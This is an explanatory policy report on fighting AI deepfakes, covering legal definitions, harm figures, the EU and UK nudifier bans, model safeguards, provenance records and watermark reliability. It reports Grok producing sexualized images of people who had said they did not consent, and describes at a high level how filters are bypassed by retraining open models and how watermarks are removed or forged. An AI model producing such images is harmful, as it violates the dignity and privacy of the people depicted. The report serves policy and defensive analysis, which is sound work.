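# Countering AI deepfakes: restricting generative models, marking and detecting fakes, and law

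## What deepfakes are and where they can be stopped

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in November 2017 opened a forum for swapping the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but the face-swapping code went up on the software-sharing site GitHub, where other programmers kept improving it (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019). Today's deepfake tools are generative models, AI systems that make new images, video or audio from a prompt, a photo or a voice sample. In 2019 one commercial service needed 250 photos of the target and two days of processing to make a deepfake. By 2024 a single photo could be enough for a convincing video, according to *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), an open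 letter in favor of legal limits on the tools.

Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about where to stop deepfakes. Some would restrict the models and apps, some would mark or detect the files, and some would punish whoever publishes them and require platforms to remove them. Which approach works depends a good deal on the kind of harm, and the definitions of deepfakes in use tend to emphasize different harms.

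### Three definitions

The open letter covers AI-made voices, images and videos that are nonconsensual or grossly misleading and that "a reasonable person would mistake as real". It excludes slight alterations and satire that anyone can recognize as synthetic. The definition is broad enough to include a cloned voice, a fake political speech and a fake nude, but only if they could fool a reasonable person. It therefore arguably excludes a fake nude with the word "fake" printed across it, or one on a website that openly advertises fakes.

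American federal law uses a narrower term, "digital forgery". U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, shared without that person's consent. It defines a digital forgery as a computer-made intimate image that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". This excludes cloned voices, because the definition is purely visual, and fake speeches and celebrity endorsements, because they are not intimate. It is unclear whether a visibly labeled fake meets the test. A defendant could argue that the label makes the picture easy to tell from a real one, and a prosecutor could answer that the face and body in it still look real. Under another version of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the test was whether a reasonable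 person "would believe the individual is actually depicted", which a labeled fake would have been less likely to meet.

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, defines a "deep fake" as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" (consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This is the widest definition of all, since it includes even a fake photo of a burning building, but it too depends on deception. The EU's 2026 ban on nudifiers, the apps and websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, applies whether or not anyone is deceived. It covers "realistic" material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's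 explicit consent. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), material is realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, however absurd the scene and even if the body does not match the person's own. Labelling the material as fake does not exempt it. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, pictures that stop short of intimate parts (such as a fake photo of someone in a swimsuit), or non-sexual fakes used in fraud or politics.

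### How much harm

There is no reliable count of deepfakes online. Euronews (2026), citing European Parliament researchers, gives a figure of about 8 million for 2025. *Deepfake Statistics*, by the security vendor Bright Defense, attributes that figure to the firm DeepMedia, which estimated that there were roughly 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media in 2023 and projected growth from there. The 8 million figure is therefore an extrapolation and deserves little weight.

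Figures for particular harms are better, and the strongest concern children. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports a study with Interpol and ECPAT International, a network against child sexual exploitation. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and as many parents or caregivers, in each of 11 countries. Scaling up by population, the researchers estimate that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In some of the countries, that meant 1 child in 25. The samples were nationally representative, which is rare in this field, but children can report only the fakes they have heard about and may not always know whether AI made them. For the United States, Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) reports that AI-facilitated child abuse cases rose from 4,700 in 2023 to over 67,000 in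 2024. Deepfakes made up a significant share of those cases but not all, and such a steep increase probably reflects more reporting as well as more abuse.

The FBI reported complaints mentioning AI separately for the first time in its 2025 figures on online crime. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These losses were about 4 percent of the total reported. The category includes fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as deepfakes, such as cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities or relatives. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Older adults lost $352 million, says AARP, the American organization for older people, which singles out the "family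 in distress" call, where the caller uses a clone of a relative's voice. The FBI warns that its numbers may be too low. Victims who don't realize that a voice was cloned have no reason to mention AI in their complaints.

Political deception is the hardest harm to measure. Recorded Future (2024), a threat-intelligence company, collected 82 deepfakes of heads of state, candidates, journalists and other prominent people from 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Because the collection covers only prominent cases, it can't show how common such deepfakes are, and the tools have had more than two years to improve since. It does show that the harms overlap, since the fakes were made to get money or sexually humiliate people as well as to win votes.

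### Where the 96 and 99 percent figures come from

Politicians and campaigners often say that more than 90 percent of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99 percent of those show women. Three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly made versions of this claim in one debate in January 2026, and FactCheckNI traced their numbers to two reports by security companies.

The older one is by Ajder and colleagues, who worked for the deepfake-detection company Deeptrace and gathered their data in June and July 2019. They found 14,678 deepfake videos, 96 percent of them on pornography sites: 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfakes and 802 on mainstream ones. They searched Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website", followed links from forums, and searched for "deepfake" on the ten most visited pornography sites. For other kinds of deepfakes, they relied mostly on YouTube channels that specialize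 in them. Nearly every video in the sample therefore came from a source that labeled it a deepfake. The method could not catch political fakes passed off as real, clips in private chats, cloned voices on the telephone, or still images of the kind nudifiers produce.

The same report also found that women were the subjects of 100 percent of the pornographic videos. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder told IEEE Spectrum for *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. According to Vice, that breakdown used 7,144 videos from five pornography sites. Software extracted names from the video titles, and the team looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that mainly holds well-known people. About 99 percent of the subjects were entertainers. The figure therefore describes celebrities, since this method would rarely have identified private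 individuals such as office workers or students.

The 98 and 99 percent versions come from a 2023 report by the company Security Hero, which counted 95,820 videos by what FactCheckNI describes as a similar method. Security Hero presented this as the total number of deepfake videos online, but the total must have been higher. That October, Wired's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported that an independent researcher had found at least 244,625 videos on just 35 sites.

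FactCheckNI rated the Assembly members' claims as supported, with the caveat that the technology is moving fast. The tilt toward women is too extreme to be an accident of method, and it probably persists. But the percentages are three and seven years old, and the sampling is a bigger problem than their age because they cover only videos on sites that announced what they were hosting. They also don't show how sexual deepfakes compare with voice fraud in 2026.

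### Harm with and without deception

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary because he believed his boss at the German parent company was on the phone. The firm's insurer said the voice was synthetic, though nobody has released a recording. Fraud works only if the victim believes the fake, and a fabricated speech by a candidate loses most of its effect once voters know it is fake.

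A fake nude can harm the woman it depicts even when viewers know it is fake. DeepNude, a program released in June 2019 that undressed women in photos, put a small mark reading "fake" on even its paid-for pictures, but the result was still a naked picture of a real woman that she had never agreed to. By that summer, the four largest deepfake pornography sites with viewing figures had drawn more than 134 million views. Their visitors presumably knew what they were watching, since the sites hosted nothing else. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom Ajder and colleagues consulted, said the women feel that their bodies are no longer their own and may find it hard to stay online or keep a job. UNICEF says of such abuse that "there is nothing fake about the harm it causes". The preamble to the EU's ban also bases its case on dignity, autonomy and private life, and does not mention deception.

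A label can therefore defeat a fraud or a political fake if it reaches the people it is meant to deceive in time, but it can do much less for the woman in a fake nude. Proof that the image is fake helps her if a blackmailer threatens to pass it off as real, and a machine-readable mark may help a platform find copies to delete. Neither undoes the humiliation she suffers because people have already seen it.

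People can also dismiss real footage as fake, and labeling fakes does not prevent this. In late 2018 Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months. Critics called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers who cited the odd-looking video attempted a coup. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. The remedy in such a case would be a way to prove that real footage is real.

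### From model to victim

Suppose a man saves a photo of a colleague from her social media page and uploads it to a nudifier. Half a minute later he has a fake nude of her, and that evening he posts it where her friends will see it. At least five parties could have hindered him, or still can.

The maker of the generative model inside the app can act earliest, but its options depend on how it released the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through its maker's service, so the maker can refuse a request, scan a picture before releasing it, and close the account of anyone who keeps trying. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Its maker can take precautions before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data or training the model to refuse. Afterward the maker cannot see requests or recall the files, and a user with some skill can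 retrain the model or delete its filters. The European Union's preamble suggests that providers who keep control through a web interface could track and report misuse, and the corrections it expects depend on how a system was released. DeepNude was downloadable. Its creators took the website down within a week of launch, saying the world was not ready, but other people repackaged the program and kept passing it around, and two new websites offered what they called an improved version from $1 a photo.

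The next place to intervene is with the nudifier's operator and the firms that serve it. Operators want to be paid. DeepNude charged $50 for a license, and every dedicated deepfake pornography site that Ajder and colleagues found carried advertising. Web hosts, app stores, payment companies, advertising networks and search engines can each make the business harder to run, even when the underlying model is open-weight and its maker can't intervene.

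The file itself may carry a provenance record, which shows where it came from and how it was changed, or a watermark, a signal embedded in the image that software can find later. Without either, a detector can try to identify a fake from the picture alone. A nudifier's operator has little reason to add either one voluntarily.

When the man posts the picture, the platform can block it at upload or remove it on request. In the United States, a platform has 48 hours to act on a valid request, whether the image is "real or fake", and other people can save copies in that time. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty in May.

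The last person the law can target is the man who creates the picture. Under the Take It Down Act, federal prosecutors can charge him with publishing it or threatening to, but not with creating it and keeping it on his phone. The EU's ban instead applies to those who supply nudifiers and those who use them professionally. The AI Act's definition of a user excludes personal, nonprofessional activity, so punishing him is left to other laws.

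One reason to act early is the small number of suppliers. The campaign group ControlAI points out in *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) that a few companies supply the AI systems, while billions of people can use the resulting products. This reason is strongest for hosted models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can become a supplier too. Acting early also prevents the picture from being made. A cloned-voice call passes through fewer stages than the fake nude, because the caller uploads nothing for others to see. A duty to remove content therefore doesn't help, and the call can be stopped only at the voice model, the phone network or the bank, or by the victim's own suspicion.

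### Who would put the weight where

ControlAI and the open letter's signatories would give much of the responsibility to the companies that make and distribute generative models, and would hold them liable if users can easily get around their safeguards. The technology companies and publishers behind C2PA, the coalition that writes the open standard for signed provenance records, would attach these records to files so that people can check where a picture came from. Many lawmakers and victims' groups favor penalties and removal. In *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts itself and survivors of this abuse among the Act's supporters. Few of these groups would rely on one measure. The open letter also calls for criminal penalties for people who knowingly create harmful deepfakes, and it favorably mentions cameras that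 sign authentic photos. UNICEF wants governments to criminalize AI-made abuse images, developers to build in safeguards, and platforms to stop the images from circulating. In the EU, the ban on nudifiers took effect on December 2, 2026, the same day that a grace period ended and older generative systems had to start marking their output as AI-made, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

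## Restricting image and voice models

In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing pictures after the harm is done, or being transparent about them, is "not nearly enough". Campaigners had been calling for limits on the tools themselves since early 2024.

### The case for holding makers responsible

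Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put together the February 2024 open letter on the deepfake supply chain. More than 400 people had signed by the morning of its release, including two former Estonian presidents and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Tong's *'AI Godfather', Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter*. The number of signatures later reached 1,655. The letter's liability rule covers only companies whose safeguards are "too easily circumvented", so a filter that a determined expert can beat might still pass. *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* argues for regulating suppliers partly because rules aimed at creators work badly, since many creators are minors. It compares deepfakes with malware and child pornography, where the law already pursues suppliers.

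ControlAI's *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* proposes requiring developers to show that their models can't produce sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users can't easily get around the safeguards, and that the training data contains no illegal material. Companies that provide access to someone else's model would have similar duties, and victims could sue for damages. The Ban Deepfakes coalition, which includes the National Organization for Women, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Future of Life Institute, wants similar rules in American law. Cumming (2024), in *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes*, cites polling in which 84 percent of respondents would hold companies liable when their models generate fake political content. Cumming's article comes from the Future of Life Institute, a founding member of the coalition, and a poll can't show whether liability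 would work.

The law scholars Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky argue in *Deepfake Liability* (2026) that American courts could hold model makers liable under existing law. Victims struggle to identify whoever made the picture, and that person usually has too little money to be worth suing. Section 230, which shields American websites from liability for what users post, protects the platforms. That leaves the developers of generative models, whom the three scholars treat as manufacturers of a defective product. In a design-defect case, the victim typically has to show that the developer could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost, and a competitor's working filter would be good evidence of that.

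But a court would first have to accept that a model is a product, and a maker would have an obvious defense if someone else had removed its filter. The scholars' claim that these tools have "no effective safeguards" is too broad, because the big hosted services refuse many such requests. Their theory fits best where a company runs its own model, knows people are using it to undress women in images, and leaves the function on.

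### Withholding a voice model or checking consent

The surest safeguard is not to release the model. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent. But withholding a model does little if competitors release a similar one, and anyone can now download an open-weight model that clones voices.

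A company that sells voice cloning can check that the speaker consents, for example by having the speaker read out a statement. Consumer Reports tested six products in 2025 for its *Assessment of AI Voice Cloning Products*. With four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio. Those companies only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had put real obstacles in the way of cloning a voice without consent. The sample is small, and the companies may have changed their checks since, but the test shows that a consent check is commercially feasible and that most of these companies had chosen not to have one.

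Checks like these belong to the service rather than the model. Once a model's files are public, nobody has to ask the speaker anything.

### Filtering data, refusing requests and scanning outputs

An image model learns what naked bodies look like from its training pictures, so its developer can try to remove nude pictures before training. Developers have a strong reason to filter training pictures whether or not it reduces deepfakes, because datasets can contain child sexual abuse material. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2023 that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained 3,226 entries suspected of being such material.

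As a defense against misuse, filtering looks weaker. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing all pictures of children from the training data. For ethical reasons they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and measured how hard it was to get that image from a filtered model. Automatic tools missed some of the children, and the filtered model still produced the target image after a few more attempts. Retraining the model on new pictures defeated even perfect filtering. They concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, and that it also makes the model worse at drawing children for innocent purposes. This is discouraging because filtering is the only safeguard that comes with the downloaded files.

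The maker of a hosted model can also refuse requests and scan the results. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, although users can sometimes get around the blocks (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Like consent checks, these blocks stop working once anyone can run the model.

Weak limits on a large hosted service can let users make sexualized images on a large scale, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women in photos that other people had posted. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared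 to show children. The definition included people in swimwear and underwear, and the study did not examine the requests, so the estimate doesn't show how many pictures were of real people who had not consented. Pictures of people in swimwear would also fall outside the EU's ban.

X restricted Grok's image function to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and said on January 14 that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reuters then had nine reporters upload clothed photos of themselves and one another and tell Grok that the person pictured had not agreed. Reuters reported in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers as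 before. The limits seem to have reduced what Grok posted publicly much more than what it could produce, and the rivals' refusals suggest that xAI could have done better.

Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations that January. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* also credits the Grok controversy with prompting the British government to act on an offense of creating such images, which it had left unused since the previous summer.

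### Cutting nudifiers off from other companies

Pressure on the companies that provide services to nudifier sites can work even when the model is open-weight, and many of those companies are well known. An Indicator analysis of 85 nudifier sites in July 2025 found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account.

One company's withdrawal rarely solves the problem, because operators can move elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on another site, Hugging Face, though that was still a fraction of what Civitai had hosted.

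*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a legal duty for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. It also proposes that search engines remove all results for any domain the authorities have seized. For now, the European Commission is using its existing powers over large platforms. On December 2 it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services.

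### What the EU's ban requires

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In Article 5(1) of the AI Act, point (ba) of the ban now covers nonconsensual intimate material, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that child sexual abuse material can be wholly synthetic, not based on a photo of a real child.

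The duties fall differently on providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

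The first covers a nudifier marketed for undressing people, and the second could cover a general chatbot such as Grok. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so it is not illegal to produce it by accident or to use a badly protected system for something lawful.

Under the preamble to the text from the Council of the EU (2026), "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abusive users, though a provider need not use all of them. A service that makes nude images with consent must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, and a tick-box would hardly be enough. Medical uses and clothing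 try-on apps remain lawful, and providers may still develop the underlying technical capability.

The final rules place less liability on open-weight developers than critics feared. The German group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding them liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyze research and leave the market to a few large corporations. Under the final rules, Köver explains, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as a new system. The original developer can still be liable if the model undresses people as released. How liability is divided depends largely on how big a change must be to count as a "significant technical modification", since retraining an image model can take less than half an hour. The Commission's guidelines on the ban, whose draft is open for comment until January 8, 2027, are the natural place to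 define the term.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Most nudifier operators are probably small. One with a turnover of €3 million would face a fine of at most €210,000, and authorities would still have to find the operator and collect the money. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

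National authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, which appear to include Grok. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

### Britain's criminal offense

Britain uses prison sentences rather than turnover-based fines. The government announced its plan on December 18, 2025, according to BBC News' *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025), shortly before the Grok wave. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating fake intimate images. A tool is covered if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. The offense has been in force since June 29, 2026, and the Home Office issued guidance to police in October.

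The British law is stricter than the EU's in one respect. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, say that it covers these tools whether or not the people in the pictures consent. The supplier then has to prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual use. Directors who agreed to the offense can be prosecuted along with their company. Internet providers are not liable for tools they store unknowingly, provided they remove the tools promptly once they know.

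The offense applies in England and Wales, and to British people and companies acting abroad. It is much harder to enforce against a foreign operator with no staff or money in Britain. A separate offense, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers tools made for creating child sexual abuse images and extends to possessing one. As of August 2026, no date had been set for this second offense to take effect.

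### Nudifiers on the first day of the ban

Nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning of December 2, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) in Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The sites' main response to the law seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

Indicator then tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic picture of an invented woman or man. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented person avoided harming a real one, but it also limits the finding, because the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could in theory block real faces and allow invented ones. That seems unlikely, but an outsider can't check it without uploading a real person's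 photo. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or create a legally protected test with photos donated by volunteers.

The audit gives regulators a baseline and suggests that few large operators had withdrawn from Europe before the ban started. It can't show that the ban has failed, because it took place within hours of the start.

### Do open models defeat the whole approach?

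The main objection is that people can already download the models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, found almost 35,000 image models in the public listings on Civitai and Hugging Face that users had adapted to depict a particular person. These models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96 percent, and some targets were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Adapting a model took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The listings don't show what people made with the models, though many descriptions signaled sexual intent.

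Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have, so most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model. For example, the same voice-cloning model can restore a patient's lost speech or help a scammer pose as a grandson who needs bail money, and the audio alone doesn't reveal which. A model can't detect consent to a nude picture either, but a service built on it can ask for proof. And no context makes a sexual image of a child acceptable. The argument is therefore stronger against relying on the model alone than against regulating the services built on it.

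Those who favor restrictions can reply that most abusers take the easy route. The ten sites in Indicator's ranking drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU, according to estimates by the web-traffic company Similarweb. At least two of the sites sent photos to what they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their customers could in principle have downloaded such a model and run it themselves, but they used a website that required no skill. Grok is even stronger evidence, because open-weight models had been able to undress people in photos for years, but huge numbers of these images appeared on X only when a popular app made creating them as easy as posting a reply.

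Making these tools harder to use probably deters impulsive users most, such as a teenager with a classmate's photo, and deters a determined stalker or a professional fraudster much less. The case for restricting services is therefore considerably stronger for fake nudes than for voice fraud, where the caller expects to make enough money to justify the extra effort.

Traffic data could test whether the ban works. If it does, visits from the EU should fall over the coming months relative to visits from elsewhere, and smaller sites should not pick up the difference. A drop at the ten largest sites alone would prove little, because operators can change domains and users can hide that they are in the EU. Traffic data doesn't show how many pictures are made, and it misses people who run a model at home. Researchers would also need surveys of victims and reports from schools and hotlines before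 they could say that fewer people were being harmed.

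## Provenance records, watermarks and detectors

Limits on image and voice models do little about open-weight models already in circulation, and they can't help anyone prove that a real recording is real. Supporters of marking and detection would leave the models alone and help people tell what is real and what is generated. Filmmakers, advertisers and satirists could then keep tools that a strict filter would take away. One part of this plan needs no cooperation from forgers, because a camera or newsroom can sign its own authentic pictures. A signed recording might have settled the dispute over the Gabonese president's video. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call "certifying reality itself" a priority.

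### The standard and the White House promises

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to persuade companies, newsrooms and creators to adopt provenance records. A separate body, C2PA, writes the standard for these records. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, which is now a Linux Foundation project with more than 300 participating organizations and individuals, according to a C2PA explainer (2025).

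In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, among other things, to develop "robust mechanisms", meaning provenance records, watermarks or both, for sound and images from their public AI systems. They also promised tools for checking whether their own system had made a particular file. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) applies these promises only to models more powerful than any then available, and only to systems that a company introduces after building its watermark. A mark need not identify the user, so it may reveal which service made a fake but not who ordered it. The document sets no deadline or penalty and does not require social networks to show the marks. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed that September, contains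 the same clause.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what each had made public by the end of 2024. Watermarking and provenance had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92.2 percent, compared with 53 percent overall. But half the companies received full scores because they had no image or audio models, and so nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent, with Apple scoring zero. Companies earned points for published policies and tools, so a company could score well even if uploading a picture removed its marks.

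### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports the C2PA standard, as some recent Leica, Nikon and Canon models do. The camera and the viewer's software then go through four steps:

1. The camera writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They might record that this device created the picture, and when.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact bytes, and adds it to the statements. If anyone changes the picture, the code no longer matches.
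3. It signs the whole bundle with a secret key. If anyone rewrites a statement, the signature fails.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and checks that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

An editor who later crops the photo can add a new credential that refers to the original. If every check passes, the viewer knows that a particular signer vouched for the statements in the credential and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the statements are true. Someone who steals a signing key could present an AI-made picture as a photograph. Young and colleagues consider ordinary offline cameras too easy to compromise for high-confidence results, and want manufacturers to keep the keys in secure hardware.

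A more common problem arises when the photographer posts the picture. Most social networks resize and recompress uploads, which changes the bytes even if the picture looks the same, so the old hash no longer matches. Many platforms also discard the record. If the signer kept a copy of the record in a database, a watermark or a fingerprint can help find it. The watermark is embedded in the picture and carries the record's reference number. The fingerprint is a code computed from how the picture looks, and it can match the picture to near-identical copies. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested both methods on the same altered copies of images, and at least one method worked on 69 percent of them. The three work for a provenance company, though they tested openly available tools.

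A missing record therefore proves nothing, especially since hardly any authentic photos carry one. *C2PA content credentials* (2026), from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports credentials on 15 of 6,845 news images in July 2026. IPTC's crawler takes the lead picture from up to 20 recent articles on each site in a curated list of news publishers, according to *About Metawatch* (2026), so the count doesn't cover social media or private snapshots. Even 15 overstates adoption, because six of the images bore OpenAI's signature and so were presumably not photographs, and four came from IPTC's own website. By November 1 the share had risen from 0.22 to 0.54 percent, or about 40 of 7,350 images, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026).

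### Watermark detection as a statistical test

A watermark detector extracts a string of bits from any image, marked or not, and compares it with the watermark's string. If the watermark is 48 bits long, about 24 of the bits extracted from an unmarked image should match by chance, since each has a one in two chance of matching. The operator has to decide how many matches are too many to attribute to chance.

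Suppose the operator requires at least 41. There are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, possible strings, and about 88 million of them match the mark in 41 or more places:

[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

Here C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose 41 positions out of 48. An unmarked image has about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing, or roughly 300 false alarms per billion images. Requiring 44 matches would cut that to less than one per billion, but the mark would survive four damaged bits instead of seven.

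The calculation holds only if the bits from unmarked files behave like coin tosses, and sometimes they don't. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of WavMark, an audio watermark, in which the bits extracted from genuine speech were heavily skewed toward 0. This made the theoretical false positive rate, the share of unmarked files wrongly flagged, wrong in practice. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a worse case in TrustMark, a family of image watermarks whose built-in detectors flagged between 5.9 and 15.3 percent of unmarked images. Even the lower rate would mean 59 million false alarms per billion unmarked images. The researchers recommend testing for the specific bits the checker expects, and anyone who deploys a watermark should also measure its errors on real unmarked files.

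Google runs the largest known system, SynthID. One neural network adds an invisible signal to each finished image, and another looks for it. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested a version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 images and 30 kinds of everyday alteration, such as compression, cropping and color changes. It found 99.98 percent of the marks, and 99.72 percent when each alteration was as severe as the test allowed. They had set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. That rate is acceptable for checking one suspicious image, but it would produce a million false alarms in a scan of a billion unmarked ones. Google ran this test itself, and the test did not cover deliberate attacks.

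### Removing and forging watermarks

Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, and a mathematical argument supports this. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without badly damaging the content. The paper proves that no such watermark can exist under two main conditions: the attacker can judge whether an altered output is still good, and can make small changes that often keep it good. Better AI tools make both conditions easier to meet. But the proof doesn't show that removal is cheap or easy for everyone, so a watermark could still catch the many people who never try to remove it.

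Experiments suggest that skilled attackers can usually remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite a winning competition entry that removed them almost perfectly with minimal damage to the images, and they expect state-backed attackers to defeat watermarks, fingerprints and signed records alike. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made faces, cites evidence that even basic alterations can weaken SynthID's signal, which is hard to reconcile with Google's figures. In the broadest recent test, *WARP* (2026), Abud, Yakushev and colleagues ran 34 removal techniques against 32 watermarks. Some watermarks that survived ordinary editing were highly vulnerable to having a second watermark added on top.

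Forgery may do more damage than removal, because it can discredit real pictures. Young and colleagues describe a "reversal attack", in which someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine news photo. The editing tool accurately records that AI changed part of the picture, but a crude checking tool then labels the photo AI-generated. To counter this, the researchers propose showing viewers the original and the region that changed. A watermark reader that reports only yes or no would make the attack easier.

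### Why detectors struggle

A detector can in principle catch a fake that its maker deliberately left unmarked, including the output of most nudifiers. Developers train it on real and generated examples, and it learns the faint traces left by the generators that made the fakes. It can miss fakes from a new generator, which leaves different traces, and fakes shared on a platform whose compression blurs the traces it learned.

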